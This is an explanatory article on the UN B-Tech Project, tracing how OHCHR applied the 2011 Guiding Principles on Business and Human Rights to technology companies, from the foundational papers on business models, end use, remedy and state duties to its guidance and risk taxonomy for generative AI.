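# The UN B-Tech Project: applying the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to technology and AI companies

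## The UN Guiding Principles and the launch of B-Tech, 2011 to 2019

The UN B-Tech Project interprets the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights for technology companies, their investors and the states that regulate them. The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), or UN Human Rights Office, launched the project in 2019 and runs it. According to the magazine UN Today, B-Tech offers practical guidance, policy recommendations, advice on interpretation, and meetings among companies, civil society and officials. It does not write law, and it has no power to inspect a company, order changes to a product or punish anyone. Its influence depends on the standing of the principles and on the willingness of companies and governments to use them.

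### Where the principles came from

Human rights treaties bind states but generally place no direct legal duties on companies, and for decades the UN could not settle what companies owed to the people they affect. Governments spent much of the 1970s and 1980s negotiating a code of conduct for transnational corporations and then gave up, according to the American Society of International Law's *The Human Rights Council Endorses “Guiding Principles” for Corporations*. In 2005 the UN Commission on Human Rights asked the Secretary-General to appoint a special representative to clarify companies' human rights responsibilities. He appointed John Ruggie, a professor at Harvard.

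Ruggie held the post for six years. In 2008 he presented a framework called "Protect, Respect and Remedy", and the Human Rights Council, the commission's successor, asked him to make it usable. He and his team convened 47 consultations and expert meetings, and an online draft in 2010 drew thousands of responses from more than 100 countries, according to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions About the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2014). In March 2011 he presented the resulting 31 principles to the Council in his final report, *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011).

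The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles without a vote on 16 June 2011. Twenty-eight countries had joined the resolution's twelve original sponsors. The next day, the Institute for Human Rights and Business wrote in *UN Adopts Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) that the backing "could not be stronger". Campaigners were less enthusiastic. On the eve of the decision, non-governmental organisations had listed three main shortcomings in a joint statement, reported by the children's rights network CRIN.

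### Three pillars and their legal status

The first pillar is the duty of states to protect people against abuse by third parties, including companies, by taking appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress it. Under the commentary in the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), a state is not automatically responsible for what a private company does, but it may breach its own obligations if it fails to take these steps. The commentary recommends a "smart mix" of national and international, mandatory and voluntary measures. It also notes that international human rights law at the time did not generally require states to regulate what their companies did abroad, though it did not generally forbid this either. This gap matters for technology because it generally left governments free not to regulate their software exporters' conduct abroad.

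The second pillar is the responsibility of companies to respect human rights. They should avoid infringing people's rights and address any harm they are involved in. This responsibility applies to every company, whatever its size or sector, and covers all internationally recognised rights, including at a minimum those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two covenants of 1966 and the core labour conventions. It applies even where the local government is unable or unwilling to protect people's rights. A company cannot offset a failure to respect rights by doing good elsewhere.

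The third pillar is access to remedy. States must give victims a way to obtain redress, through the courts or by other means, and companies should set up or join complaints channels that affected people can use directly. A remedy may be an apology, restitution, compensation, a fine, an injunction or a guarantee that the harm will not recur. Complaints channels should be trustworthy, accessible and predictable, among other criteria. Companies should not use them to keep people out of court.

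The Guiding Principles are not a treaty that states can ratify, and their opening provisions state that they should not be read as creating new obligations in international law. The United Nations still rejects the view that they are "just voluntary". It points out that states have mostly accepted the duty to protect already, by ratifying human rights treaties. Companies may face the same expectations under national law or in contracts with customers and suppliers, and those that ignore them risk their reputation with staff, consumers and investors.

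The argument is much stronger for states than for companies. Where neither national law nor a contract covers human rights, a company faces little beyond public pressure. The exception is gross abuse, such as torture or enforced disappearance. Companies should treat the risk of contributing to it as a legal compliance issue, because courts in a growing number of places can hear claims over it.

### Due diligence, step by step

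Most of the practical work under the second pillar is called human rights due diligence. The term comes from business, where due diligence usually means looking for risks to the company, but here the company looks for risks it poses to other people. It may do this within its ordinary risk management, as long as that covers risks to those people as well as to itself. The company first makes a public commitment to respect human rights, in a policy approved at its most senior level. Principle 17 then sets out a continuing process, which should start as early as possible in a new activity, and Principles 18 to 21 describe its four steps.

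The company begins by assessing actual and potential harm. It identifies who may be affected, lists the rights at stake and projects how the planned activity could damage them. To do this, it draws on human rights expertise and consults the people concerned. According to the commentary, the company should repeat the assessment before a product launch, a move into a new market or a major change of policy, when conditions in a country shift, and periodically after that. A company with too many suppliers and customers to examine each one should identify the areas of greatest risk and start there.

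Next, the company integrates the findings and acts on them. Someone at the right level must be responsible for each problem, and the budget and decision process must allow a response. The company fails at this step if the assessment stays with the human rights team while the sales team signs contracts.

Third, the company tracks whether its response has worked, using both figures and qualitative evidence, and asks the people affected as well as its own staff. Finally, it communicates what it has done. It should give outsiders enough information to judge whether the response was adequate, without endangering people or disclosing legitimate commercial secrets. Where the risks are severe, the company should report formally.

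Due diligence can help a company defend itself against legal claims by showing that it took every reasonable step, but it does not by itself release the company from liability.

### Cause, contribute, directly linked

What a company should do at the second step depends on how it is involved in the harm. Principles 13 and 19 distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it through a business relationship. For example, a company that sells face recognition software to a police force could be involved in any of these three ways.

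If the company builds its database by gathering photographs of millions of people without a lawful basis, its own conduct infringes their privacy, so it causes the harm and should stop.

Suppose a company sells the police a system that often misidentifies members of one ethnic group. The company knows this from its own tests but doesn't disclose it, and officers arrest the wrong people. Although the police make the arrests, the company has contributed to the harm because its choices helped bring them about, including its choice not to disclose the defect, since the principles count omissions as conduct. The company should end its contribution by repairing or withdrawing the system, and use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm. Leverage is the ability to change the wrongful practices of another party that does harm.

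In the last case, the software works well, the company has vetted the buyer, and the contract limits use to finding missing children, but the police use it to identify peaceful demonstrators anyway. The company has not contributed to the harm, but the harm is directly linked to its product. It should use its leverage and, if it has too little, seek more, for instance by offering training or acting jointly with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether leaving would itself hurt people. A company that cannot easily do without the customer gets some latitude, but the graver the abuse, the sooner it needs to see change. While it stays, it should be able to show its continuing efforts and must accept the consequences of the connection.

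The classification also determines a company's responsibility for remedy. A company that causes or contributes to harm should provide for remedy or cooperate in it. A company that is only directly linked to the harm need not, though it may choose to help. The distinction between contributing to harm and being linked to it therefore matters a great deal, but the 2011 text defines neither "cause" nor "contribute".

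B-Tech later interpreted "cause" and "contribute" broadly. OHCHR's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), one of the project's early papers, accepts that a company may cause or contribute to harm in some situations where a third party uses its product to do the damage. In a 2022 report to the Human Rights Council, OHCHR counted design, marketing, sale and licensing among a technology company's own activities. On that reading, a company has a weak defence in blaming the customer if it could have designed the product to prevent the harm.

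### Which harms come first

A company often cannot address every harm at once. Under Principle 24, it should begin with the most severe harms and those that delay would make impossible to repair. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, and how far those people can be restored to their earlier situation or an equivalent one. Money counts towards the third factor only to the extent that it achieves that restoration.

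Ordinary risk assessment weighs severity against probability. OHCHR's interpretive guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), explains that severity dominates in human rights work, and that probability helps set the order of work only in some circumstances. For the face recognition company, a modest chance that police will detain and torture a dissident would outrank the near certainty that a faulty match will delay travellers at a gate. The company ranks each impact relative to its others, so no harm is too minor to consider. Small companies can use simpler procedures, but a start-up of ten people whose product can do grave harm still needs measures that match the severity of that harm.

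### Why technology needed its own reading

The principles covered technology from the start. The 2012 guide defines a company's value chain to include both its suppliers and those who receive its products, and the United Nations was already using the example of companies that hand customer data to states pursuing dissidents. But experience in applying the principles to technology was lacking. The best-known applications concerned factories and suppliers, where a buyer can at least send an auditor. RELX's *Addressing Adverse Human Rights Impacts Connected to Product Misuse* notes that customers had received much less attention than suppliers.

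In its 2022 report, *The practical application of the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, OHCHR observed that harm from digital technology shows up mostly in its use. One of its examples is an employer who uses social networking tools to monitor and intimidate staff. Most of a technology company's human rights risk therefore lies with its customers. Harm can occur even when customers use a product as intended, as when police buy face recognition to identify people in a crowd.

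Scale makes this harder. According to OHCHR's *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), companies must keep making decisions about products that all sorts of institutions and individuals can use, almost anywhere. An online service can reach millions of people before its maker has met any of them, which makes it hard to apply a method that relies on consulting those affected. Privacy International's *United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* states that technology companies had also escaped the scrutiny that other industries received, because their products are complex and the social effects new.

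Ruggie had traced the business and human rights problem to "governance gaps", which arose because globalisation extended the reach of companies faster than societies could manage the consequences. OHCHR's *An introduction to the UN Guiding Principles in the age of technology* (2020) drew a parallel with the speed of technological change. The parallel is reasonable, but it supports almost any kind of regulation. The case for using these particular principles rests more on governments having already agreed to them.

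### The consultation of 2019 and the scoping paper

OHCHR informally consulted companies, states, civil society and other experts in the spring of 2019. In June it presented a draft scoping paper at a consultation in Tunis, held alongside RightsCon, a large conference on human rights and technology. OHCHR (2019) accepted written comments on the draft from 6 August to 2 September, and the final version came out in November.

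IGF's *Business and Human Rights in Technology Project* (2019), a session description for a UN forum on internet policy, gives the fullest account of OHCHR's reasons for the project. OHCHR acknowledged that digital technology had helped activism and health care, then listed recent harms: hate speech that worsened ethnic conflicts, state surveillance, discrimination by algorithms, and the live-streaming of the Christchurch terrorist attack. Public alarm had prompted a rush of regulation and company initiatives, which OHCHR feared would be ad hoc, fragmented and out of line with international standards. OHCHR's *UN Human Rights Business & Human Rights in Technology scoping paper* (2019) therefore proposed to apply all three pillars of the Guiding Principles together. It promised to give companies a clearer picture of responsible conduct, help policymakers choose a smart mix of measures, and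 offer victims workable models of remedy.

The paper divided the work into four focus areas:

- human rights risks in business models, meaning harm that follows from how a company makes its money;
- due diligence and end use, that is, what customers and others do with a product after its sale or release;
- accountability and remedy;
- the smart mix of regulation and policy.

The Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Investor Alliance Submission to United Nations B-Tech Project* (2019) had listed the same four from the draft, so the consultation did not change the main structure. But OHCHR's *Key takeaways from written submissions received from the open consultation* (2019) records calls to treat state duties as a theme throughout the work, look beyond "big tech", address labour rights, and recognise that investors have their own responsibility to respect human rights.

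The sharpest comments came from Derechos Digitales, a digital rights organisation based in Chile. It supported the project and agreed with its focus areas, but complained in *UN Human Rights Business and Human Rights in Technology Project (B-Tech)* that the RightsCon consultation had included no representative from Latin America, although dozens of the region's organisations were at the conference. It warned that this absence could skew the results from the outset.

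Its other objections were substantive. It argued that companies owned for the benefit of shareholders would keep treating human rights as secondary, whatever procedures they adopted. It called for remedies for whole communities as well as individuals, and asked who should be liable when the harm may be inherent in the technology, as with surveillance tools. Due diligence is poorly suited to that last question because it assumes that a company can usually find a safer way to make and sell its product. OHCHR planned to respond in short, practical papers issued as the project progressed, and began publishing them in 2020.

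## The foundational papers on technology companies, 2020 to 2022

Between July 2020 and May 2021, OHCHR set out its reading of the principles in a series of "foundational papers". It had planned seven but published ten, because the single paper it intended on remedy grew into four. OHCHR wrote them to start discussions that would later produce guidance and tools, so they are clearer about what a company should consider than about exactly what it must do. *Key characteristics of business respect for human rights* (2020) warned against treating due diligence as a simple compliance exercise, and said that companies that took due diligence seriously would need to improve their product design and revisit their business models.

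### Business models

OHCHR published the earliest paper, *Addressing Business Model Related Human Rights Risks*, in July 2020. It divides a business model into three parts. The value proposition is what a company offers and to whom. The value chain here is how the company delivers its offer and what it relies on, including where it gets its data and how it uses them. The revenue model is how the company makes money. Any of these can put people at risk. For a maker of surveillance tools, the greatest risk may come from its choice of customers; for a data broker, from its data sources; and for a free social network, from its dependence on advertising.

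OHCHR's main claim is that some harm results from how a company makes money, rather than from isolated incidents. On a social network, algorithms promote posts that keep people on the site, because longer visits bring in more advertising revenue. They also promote inflammatory and abusive posts, even if nobody intended it, and deleting individual posts does not remove the cause. OHCHR also cites complaints that short-term rental platforms push up rents and reduce the housing stock, and that gig-economy companies depend for their profits on workers without sick pay or the freedom to organise.

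To explain the idea, OHCHR compared these companies with fast fashion. A brand that promises the latest style at a very low price locks itself into buying practices that squeeze its suppliers, who then struggle to guarantee basic labour rights. The comparison fits gig work well, since low prices there can also depend on workers bearing the cost. It fits social media less well, because a network could rank posts differently and still sell advertising, though perhaps less of it. OHCHR did not estimate what any company would lose by changing, which makes it hard to tell whether a harm is inherent to the business model or comes from a practice the company could change.

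OHCHR did not conclude that a company must abandon a model because it carries inherent risks. The company has to show that it is taking reasonable steps to prevent, reduce and remedy the harm. OHCHR listed five things that business leaders should be prepared to do:

- review the incentives of top managers and of design, marketing and sales teams, so that they reward preventing harm as well as raising revenue;
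- stress-test products for severe harm, instead of designing only for revenue or for the convenience of most users;
- examine plans to test products or expand in new markets, where weak legal protection, low digital literacy or political conditions may make the harm worse;
- work with competitors, customers, civil society and governments on common standards;
- play a constructive part when governments write laws to protect the people whom the business puts at risk, and not undermine those laws by lobbying.

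If the company still cannot prevent or reduce the harm effectively, it has to change its business model or some feature of it. It may do so alone, with the rest of its industry or because a regulator requires it. Allowing for joint action and regulation is sensible, because a company that gives up a profitable practice alone may lose the business to a competitor. Changes can also cause harm. OHCHR gave the example of an anonymous message board, whose guarantee of privacy protects its users but makes it harder to find and remove people who incite violence.

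OHCHR did not define what "reasonable action" looks like in practice, saying that companies, investors, governments and civil society would need further talks to agree on it. This weakens the paper's most ambitious part. A company may keep its business model as long as its steps are reasonable, and must change it when they are not effective, but OHCHR set no test for either and named nobody to apply one. A social network could adjust its ranking system, publish a report on the adjustment and say it had done enough. There is a case for leaving the standard open, since a dating app and a cloud provider need different safeguards, and outsiders can still check some of the five actions, such as whether bonuses depend on safety. But little had changed two years later. BSR, a consultancy that has carried out around 100 human rights assessments with technology companies, wrote in *Applying the UNGPs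 to Technology* that practitioners could still do more to define due diligence on a business model. Global Partners Digital and five groups from Africa, Asia and Latin America wrote in a joint submission, *Call for input to the High Commissioner report on the practical application* (2022), that they had yet to see a technology company publish an assessment of its whole business model.

The paper also addressed investors, whose responsibility to respect human rights had come up in the 2019 consultation. Venture capital firms can influence a start-up's business model while it is still taking shape, so OHCHR asks them to consider human rights before they invest and throughout the investment. At a minimum, it says, they should arrange funding so that there is time to evaluate the risks and find ways to avoid them. This conflicts with the practice of releasing products quickly and at scale, which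 OHCHR identified as an industry-wide risk because it can undermine a company's due diligence.

Investors in listed companies, including minority shareholders and index funds, should also act. A fund that tracks an index cannot easily sell one company's shares, but it can write to the managers, meet them and file shareholder resolutions. According to the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *The Practical Application of the UN Guiding Principles* (2022), 76 investors with more than US$5.85 trillion in assets wrote to 26 technology companies in July 2021 about digital rights and surveillance-based business models. Twelve companies entered a continuing dialogue. Shareholders also filed proposals at Facebook and at Alphabet, Google's parent company, asking the boards to assess the human rights impact of targeted advertising. OHCHR's paper did not prompt this work, as the investors had begun it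 in late 2018.

### End use

In December 2020 OHCHR published two papers on end use, one on finding the risks and the other on acting on them.

OHCHR wants a company to look broadly at first, from design and promotion to licensing, contracts and use, and then focus on the most severe harms. The company should consult outsiders before it sets its priorities and explain its choice to them afterwards. As Global Partners Digital described the method, a company can rank products, services, users or settings, and where likelihood matters, it considers who the users are and what local law and policy allow.

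Suppose a company sells software that transcribes and searches recorded speech. A newspaper uses it for interviews, a call centre for customer complaints and an interior ministry for intercepted telephone calls. The ministry's use is the highest priority, because a false match could put someone in prison, and weak courts would make that more likely. The call centre's use is still a concern, because managers could use the transcripts to intimidate staff. The company would miss most of these risks if it assessed only the software and not who was buying it.

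In the paper on taking action, OHCHR says a company must first scrutinise and adapt its own practices, and is then expected to influence business partners, peers and others. This order matters in cases of misuse, because a company can contribute to a harm that somebody else carries out. The software company would contribute if it tailored its product to the ministry's telephone intercepts, knowing that the ministry was jailing journalists. If the ministry had instead bought the standard version through a reseller and hidden its purpose, the company would more likely be only linked to the harm, and it might exert leverage by enforcing the licence terms or withholding updates.

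OHCHR acknowledged in the business model paper that commercial interests can strongly discourage a company from identifying and discussing the risks of a technology its success depends on. It also observed that the more powerful a tool is for legitimate purposes, the more harm it can probably do in the wrong hands. Due diligence is meant to keep companies from staying deliberately ignorant of risks, but an outsider can rarely tell whether a company missed a risk or chose not to look for it.

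Two gaps remained in 2022. Global Partners Digital asked for explicit guidance on how a company's responsibility for harm it is linked to varies with its size, power and geographical reach, particularly for small and young companies. BSR called for more engagement with people harmed by products they never use, such as targets of violence connected to online hate speech. It added that solutions often work better across a whole sector, whereas most assessments cover a single company.

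### Remedy

The four papers on remedy date from January 2021. OHCHR's *Access to remedy and the technology sector* (2021), the one on basic concepts, states that a remedy must be effective to meet international standards, and that the people affected are the best judges of whether it is.

Such people can turn to the courts, to state bodies outside the courts (such as data protection authorities, equality bodies and some ombudsperson services), or to complaint systems run by companies or other private organisations. In a companion paper, OHCHR called this arrangement a "remedy ecosystem". The idea is that whoever designs one of these channels should consider how it works with the others, so that a person who complains to the wrong body can find the right one. OHCHR regards effective courts as critical to the system and gives states the pivotal role in it. Beyond that, it encourages each participant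 to consider what it could contribute, which is a weak way to assign work when no one has volunteered.

Global Partners Digital gave four reasons why courts have particular trouble with technology. The people harmed may live in many countries, beyond the reach of any one court. Rules on who may sue can prevent a large group from bringing a claim together. Online harm may need an immediate remedy, but litigation is slow. And judges may not understand the technology well enough to evaluate the claim. The organisation still wanted courts to be central, but concluded that the company will often be the only party able to act in time.

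In *Designing and implementing effective company-based grievance mechanisms* (2021), OHCHR argued that a direct response from the company will often be the quickest way to get a remedy, and that complaints can alert a company to problems before they grow. A company's complaint system should cover all the rights the company may harm. For example, a social network that only takes complaints about deleted posts does not help someone whose address a stranger has published.

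To judge whether such a system works, OHCHR relies on the eight criteria in Principle 31 of the Guiding Principles. The system should be:

- legitimate, so that the people it serves trust it and someone answers for its fairness;
- accessible, so that they know about it and get help with obstacles such as language or cost;
- predictable, with a known procedure and a rough timetable;
- equitable, giving complainants reasonable access to the information and advice they need;
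- transparent, about the progress of each case and about the system's overall performance;
- compatible with rights, in its outcomes as well as its procedure;
- a source of learning, so that the company prevents the same harm from recurring;
- built on dialogue with the people who are meant to use it.

A company that handles complaints against itself will find the first criterion the hardest to meet. In the paper on the needs of affected people, OHCHR noted that some form of independent review can make a system considerably more credible. It also described more ordinary obstacles. Complainants may fear for their safety, and they may be unable to describe their grievance in legal terms, which nobody should expect them to do. They may also not know which company to approach, because several are often involved in one product.

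BSR had encountered this last problem in its own assessments, and it left two questions open. The first was whether a cloud company that supplies AI to a bank should run a complaint channel itself or require the bank to run one. The second was who owes the remedy when vendors, customers and the firms that combine their systems all had a part in the decision.

All of these channels also depend on somebody complaining, and people harmed by an algorithm may not know that it has harmed them. A job applicant rejected by hiring software sees only the rejection. Any discrimination may appear only in the pattern of decisions across thousands of applicants, and the employer or the vendor holds those records. A complaint system could meet all eight criteria and still never receive a complaint from this applicant. Someone else has to find the harm first, either the company by testing its product or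 a regulator with access to the data.

### The duty of states

OHCHR completed the series in May 2021 with *Bridging governance gaps in the age of technology*. Its answer to the governance gaps Ruggie had described is a "smart mix" of regulation, accompanying guidance, incentives, and transparency requirements. States should write the expectation of human rights due diligence into their rules for technology companies and take care not to weaken human rights protection in the process, intentionally or not.

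Almost any set of policies could qualify as a smart mix, which makes the idea easy to agree with. OHCHR made it more specific in its 2022 report to the Human Rights Council. It noted that some states had made access to export credit partly conditional on due diligence. The US State Department had issued guidance to help companies keep foreign governments from misusing products with surveillance capabilities. OHCHR also recommended reporting standards that would let outsiders compare what companies do about their risks. Each measure gives companies a different reason to act, so a company that ignores guidance may still carry out due diligence to get export credit.

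Governments also fund technology companies and buy from them. They should use that position to make sure the companies respect human rights and, where appropriate, require due diligence in the contract. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, health authorities could have used their buying power to press for apps that protected privacy. But the debate over contact-tracing apps also concerned states' own demands for data and functions, so a government's interests as a buyer do not always match its duty to protect human rights.

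The conflict is sharpest when the state itself uses the technology, because the body that should regulate it may be part of the government that wants to use it. If a city lets an algorithm manage public infrastructure, or a welfare office relies on a private company's system to deliver benefits, the authority must supervise the company and still meet its own human rights obligations. According to OHCHR, people consulted for the 2022 report worried about a lack of protection when states outsource public services, and about the use of surveillance and face recognition by both state agencies and companies.

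OHCHR's response is "policy coherence", meaning that government departments should not work against one another. Practice was far from this, according to Global Partners Digital. Many countries that had adopted privacy laws were also introducing rules that required or encouraged surveillance of users, restricted encryption, or forced companies to store data where security agencies could easily access it. Others promoted competition among platforms to widen free expression, then gave the platforms reasons to delete too much content. BSR raised similar concerns about encryption and data storage. More regulation therefore does not necessarily mean better protection. OHCHR was developing a tool to help lawmakers check their proposals against the Guiding Principles.

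### The 2022 report to the Human Rights Council

OHCHR's staff and the people they consulted produced the foundational papers without a request from any government. A request came in July 2021, when the UN Human Rights Council (2021) adopted resolution 47/23 on new digital technologies. The Council asked OHCHR to hold an expert consultation and report on how the Guiding Principles apply in practice to technology companies. OHCHR called for written input in December and received 37 submissions, or 38 by the count in its *Summary of consultation on the practical application of the Guiding Principles* (2022). The experts met on 7 and 8 March 2022, and OHCHR submitted the report, A/HRC/50/56, to the Council's session that June.

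According to OHCHR, the foundational papers inform much of the report's substance. The project's reading of the principles is therefore in an official UN document that diplomats and campaigners can cite, although the report does not bind any state or company. The UN Human Rights Council later took note of the report "with appreciation", a polite phrase that falls short of endorsing its contents. A further expert consultation on the same subject took place on 29 November 2024, according to the United Nations' *Expert Consultation on the practical application of the [UNGPs]* (2024).

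In the report, OHCHR called governments' responses largely "reactive and ad hoc" and wrote that much of the sector had not engaged with the human rights risks of its activities. More companies were publishing human rights policies, and some released assessments of particular products. But companies kept turning to the same few civil society organisations for advice, which exhausted those organisations, and often had no direct contact with the people most at risk in the global South. Some surveillance companies were becoming less open. OHCHR also repeated Global Partners Digital's complaint that companies disclosed so little about how they conduct due diligence that outsiders could hardly judge whether it worked.

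A published policy shows that a company knows the vocabulary, but not that it has redesigned a product or turned down a customer. This limits what anyone can claim the foundational papers achieved.

Several of those who made submissions wanted governments to go further. In *Human rights and activities of tech companies*, AlgorithmWatch called for a comprehensive governance framework for opaque automated decision systems, including those that companies run for public authorities. Members of the Investor Alliance for Human Rights wanted binding legislation. They reported from their own meetings that many technology companies were doing too little to implement the Guiding Principles and that some had never heard of them. Ninety-four investors who managed or advised on more than US$6.3 trillion had already signed a statement in October 2021 supporting the European Union's plan to make human rights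 and environmental due diligence mandatory.

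## Guidance on generative AI and AI products, 2023 to 2026

B-Tech began working on generative AI in 2023, as products that write text or make images on request were spreading quickly. Its earlier papers applied to these products in principle, but generative AI puts more companies between the original developer and the person harmed. Companies build products on foundation models, which are large AI models that other developers have trained on broad data. A foundation model's developer may never learn what most of those products do, and the companies that build them usually cannot inspect the model's training data.

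B-Tech set out its position in a September 2023 statement, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech calls for rights-respecting governance and responsible business conduct surrounding artificial intelligence* (2023). It wanted AI laws and standards to make companies consider the full range of human rights, because generative AI has so many uses. Companies would then have to deal with the most severe risks. B-Tech said the rules should cover a model's supply chain as well as what customers do with the model. It also called for enforcement provisions, incentives, consultation and direct access to remedy.

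As evidence that companies could work this way, B-Tech cited Google's assessment of a tool that recognises celebrities and an assessment Microsoft commissioned of its cloud and AI services for businesses. These examples are weak evidence that companies could do the same for generative AI. An assessor can list who might use a celebrity recognition tool and whom it might hurt because the tool does only one thing, but nobody can draw up such a list for a model that answers almost any request.

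### The foundational paper

Fuller guidance followed on 27 November 2023, after six months of research and consultation. It consisted of a foundational paper, a taxonomy of human rights risks and an overview of company practice, according to UN B-Tech Project's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023). BSR, Shift (a non-profit that specialises in the Guiding Principles) and the Global Network Initiative (a coalition of technology companies, civil society groups, academics and investors) supported the work. Three days later the project held a summit in Geneva to discuss the papers. The High Commissioner, Volker Türk, complained there that AI policy initiatives were mostly inconsistent and often gave human rights too little weight, according to Global Network Initiative's *GNI Joins Panel on Applying Human Rights to Gen AI* (2024).

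OHCHR started from the position that states and companies should focus on harm to internationally agreed human rights. It found that existing AI initiatives tended to leave out the due diligence expected under the Guiding Principles and similar OECD guidelines. In *Human rights-based principles for AI governance and business*, a policy brief for a UN forum, Roehrl (2024) found the same weakness in two General Assembly resolutions, from December 2023 and March 2024. Both mention these standards, but neither endorses them or adapts them to AI.

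OHCHR also wanted governance to cover the whole value chain, which it divided into three groups. Suppliers provide knowledge and resources, such as data, the labour of people who label it, computing infrastructure and chips. A second group designs, trains, tests, releases and operates the systems. Users include businesses, governments and individuals. One company can have several roles. BSR's *Human Rights Across the GenAI Value Chain* (2025), for example, describes OpenAI as a supplier, developer and deployer. Because no single rule suits all these parties, OHCHR again recommended a smart mix of measures.

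OHCHR's most consequential claim is that thorough due diligence by the companies that develop advanced foundation models would provide an important basis for managing risk throughout the chain. The developer chooses the training data, runs the early tests and decides which requests the model will refuse. If it misses a fault, every product built on the model may inherit it, and a small company downstream may lack the access or money to find it. According to Sustainable Brands' *From Historic Foundations to Today’s Debates on Artificial Intelligence*, Mark Hodge of Shift later urged Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic to take the lead on due diligence, but added that everyone in the chain should act, including investors.

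Human rights risk depends heavily on where and how people use a model. A developer can test whether its model produces ethnic stereotypes, but it can't test what happens when a particular welfare office uses the model to summarise claims. The office therefore still has to do its own due diligence. The developer's findings make that easier, but only if the developer shares them.

Roehrl supported OHCHR's approach but thought AI governance also needed enforceable procedural rights. Roehrl's model was the Aarhus Convention of 1998, which gives the public rights to information, participation and justice in environmental decisions. Under a similar treaty on AI, people could demand information about a system before a government adopted it, and go to court if they were refused. Human rights due diligence doesn't give them this power, because the company decides whom to consult and how much to disclose.

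### The taxonomy of rights at risk

The *Taxonomy of Human Rights Risks Connected to Generative AI* supplements the foundational paper. OHCHR preferred to describe harm in terms of rights rather than with words such as "safe" or "ethical", which can mean different things to different developers. One may call a chatbot safe because it will not help to build a weapon, and another because it will not insult anyone. Rights focus attention on specific harm to people, and governments have already agreed on the texts that define those rights.

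The taxonomy covers ten rights. Each entry summarizes how generative AI may threaten the right, lists the legal texts that protect it, and gives examples. The table shows one example of a risk to each right.

| Right | Example of a risk |
|---|---|
| Freedom from physical and psychological harm | Someone makes sexual images of a real person without consent |
| Equality before the law and protection against discrimination | A model repeats racial or ethnic stereotypes |
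| Privacy | A model reveals personal details from its training data |
| Property | A developer trains a model on protected works without permission |
| Freedom of thought, religion, conscience and opinion | A chatbot steers people's opinions without their noticing |
| Freedom of expression and access to information | Fabricated articles crowd out reliable reporting |
| Taking part in public affairs | A faked recording of a candidate misleads voters |
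| Work and gaining a living | An employer replaces illustrators with an image generator |
| Rights of the child | Offenders generate child sexual abuse material |
| Culture, art and science | A model's output misrepresents smaller cultures |

OHCHR distinguished between existing risks that generative AI makes worse and new kinds of risk. Disinformation is clearly an existing risk, since propagandists produced it before generative AI but can now produce far more at lower cost. A chatbot that invents a criminal record for a real person is closer to a new kind of risk, because no human intended the false claim or even knew of it. A company can adapt existing safeguards to a familiar risk, but for a new one it may first have to work out who is responsible.

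The taxonomy was published in November 2023. OHCHR's announcement that month lists it among the three papers, and Roehrl's bibliography gives the same date. Some copies are dated May 2024, but these are probably a reissue. *A UN Report on AI and human rights highlights dangers* (Lazzaro, 2024), an article in Fortune, still presented the taxonomy as recent in June 2024.

The taxonomy shows a product team what could go wrong, but it is an incomplete basis for due diligence. It does not rank the risks by severity, which determines what a company should address first, or assign each risk to a developer, supplier or user. OHCHR's stated purpose was only to draw attention to human rights in the development and use of generative AI, and it left the division of responsibilities to the main paper. A general ranking would also mislead, because an invented quotation may do little harm in a school essay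 but serious harm in an asylum case.

The examples focus on harm that has already occurred or seems near. This makes them easier to verify, but OHCHR only briefly mentioned armed conflict and systems in which several models work together. Due diligence is hard for such systems because each developer may test its own model carefully while nobody tests the combination.

The taxonomy also wrongly attributes the right to health to Article 16 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects recognition as a person before the law. The right to health is in Article 12 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The United States has ratified the first covenant but not the second, so a US lawmaker who relied on the citation would misjudge the country's treaty obligations. The error matters less for companies, because the Guiding Principles expect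 them to respect the rights in both covenants.

### A constructed example: sexual deepfakes

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases an image model, and a small company uses it to build an app that alters photographs. The company advertises the app with hints that it can undress people. A student uses the app to make sexual images of a classmate, a 20-year-old woman, and posts them on an image-hosting site.

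The images harm the woman psychologically and violate her privacy. If the app is used mainly against women, discrimination is also at issue, and if she were under eighteen, the rights of the child would apply. The harm is severe because it can damage her health and job prospects, other users can do the same to thousands of people, and nobody can recall the copies that strangers have saved. All three companies should give it high priority.

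The app maker has the weakest defence. It designed and advertised the feature for this purpose, so it at least contributed to the harm and, on OHCHR's broad reading, may have caused it. It should withdraw the feature, delete the images it holds and compensate the woman, including for the cost of having copies removed.

The developer's duty depends on what it knew and did. If its own tests showed that the model readily made sexual images of real people, and it released the model without a filter, it contributed to the harm and shares the duty to provide a remedy. If it had instead built reasonable filters and banned such apps in its licence, and the app maker evaded both, the harm would be linked to its product, but the developer would not have contributed to it. The developer should cut off the app maker's access, but the Guiding Principles would not require it to pay compensation. If it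 had published the model for anyone to download, it could not cut off access, which is a reason to examine this risk before publication.

At first, the hosting site is also only linked to the harm, since it did not make the images and may not know about them. That becomes hard to argue once the woman reports them, because a site that then leaves them up contributes to the harm by failing to act. The site should remove the images, block further copies and help provide a remedy. National law may require some of this.

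The woman can see which site hosts the images, but she may not know which app made them and will almost certainly not know which model was used. The taxonomy does not help her identify the app or model. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* goes further by identifying how each type of company is connected to possible harm and proposing how each could reduce the risk and provide a remedy.

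### Reports to the Human Rights Council, 2025 and 2026

OHCHR presented a report to the Human Rights Council's 59th session, in June and July 2025, on how the Guiding Principles apply to technology companies, with a particular focus on AI. According to a summary by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, OHCHR asked states to require human rights due diligence throughout the life of an AI system and to make sure that victims can obtain a remedy. Its advice to companies largely restates the Guiding Principles, but stresses that companies should check whether their efforts to reduce gender-related harm are working. OHCHR also advised investors to favour companies that respect human rights when developing and using AI.

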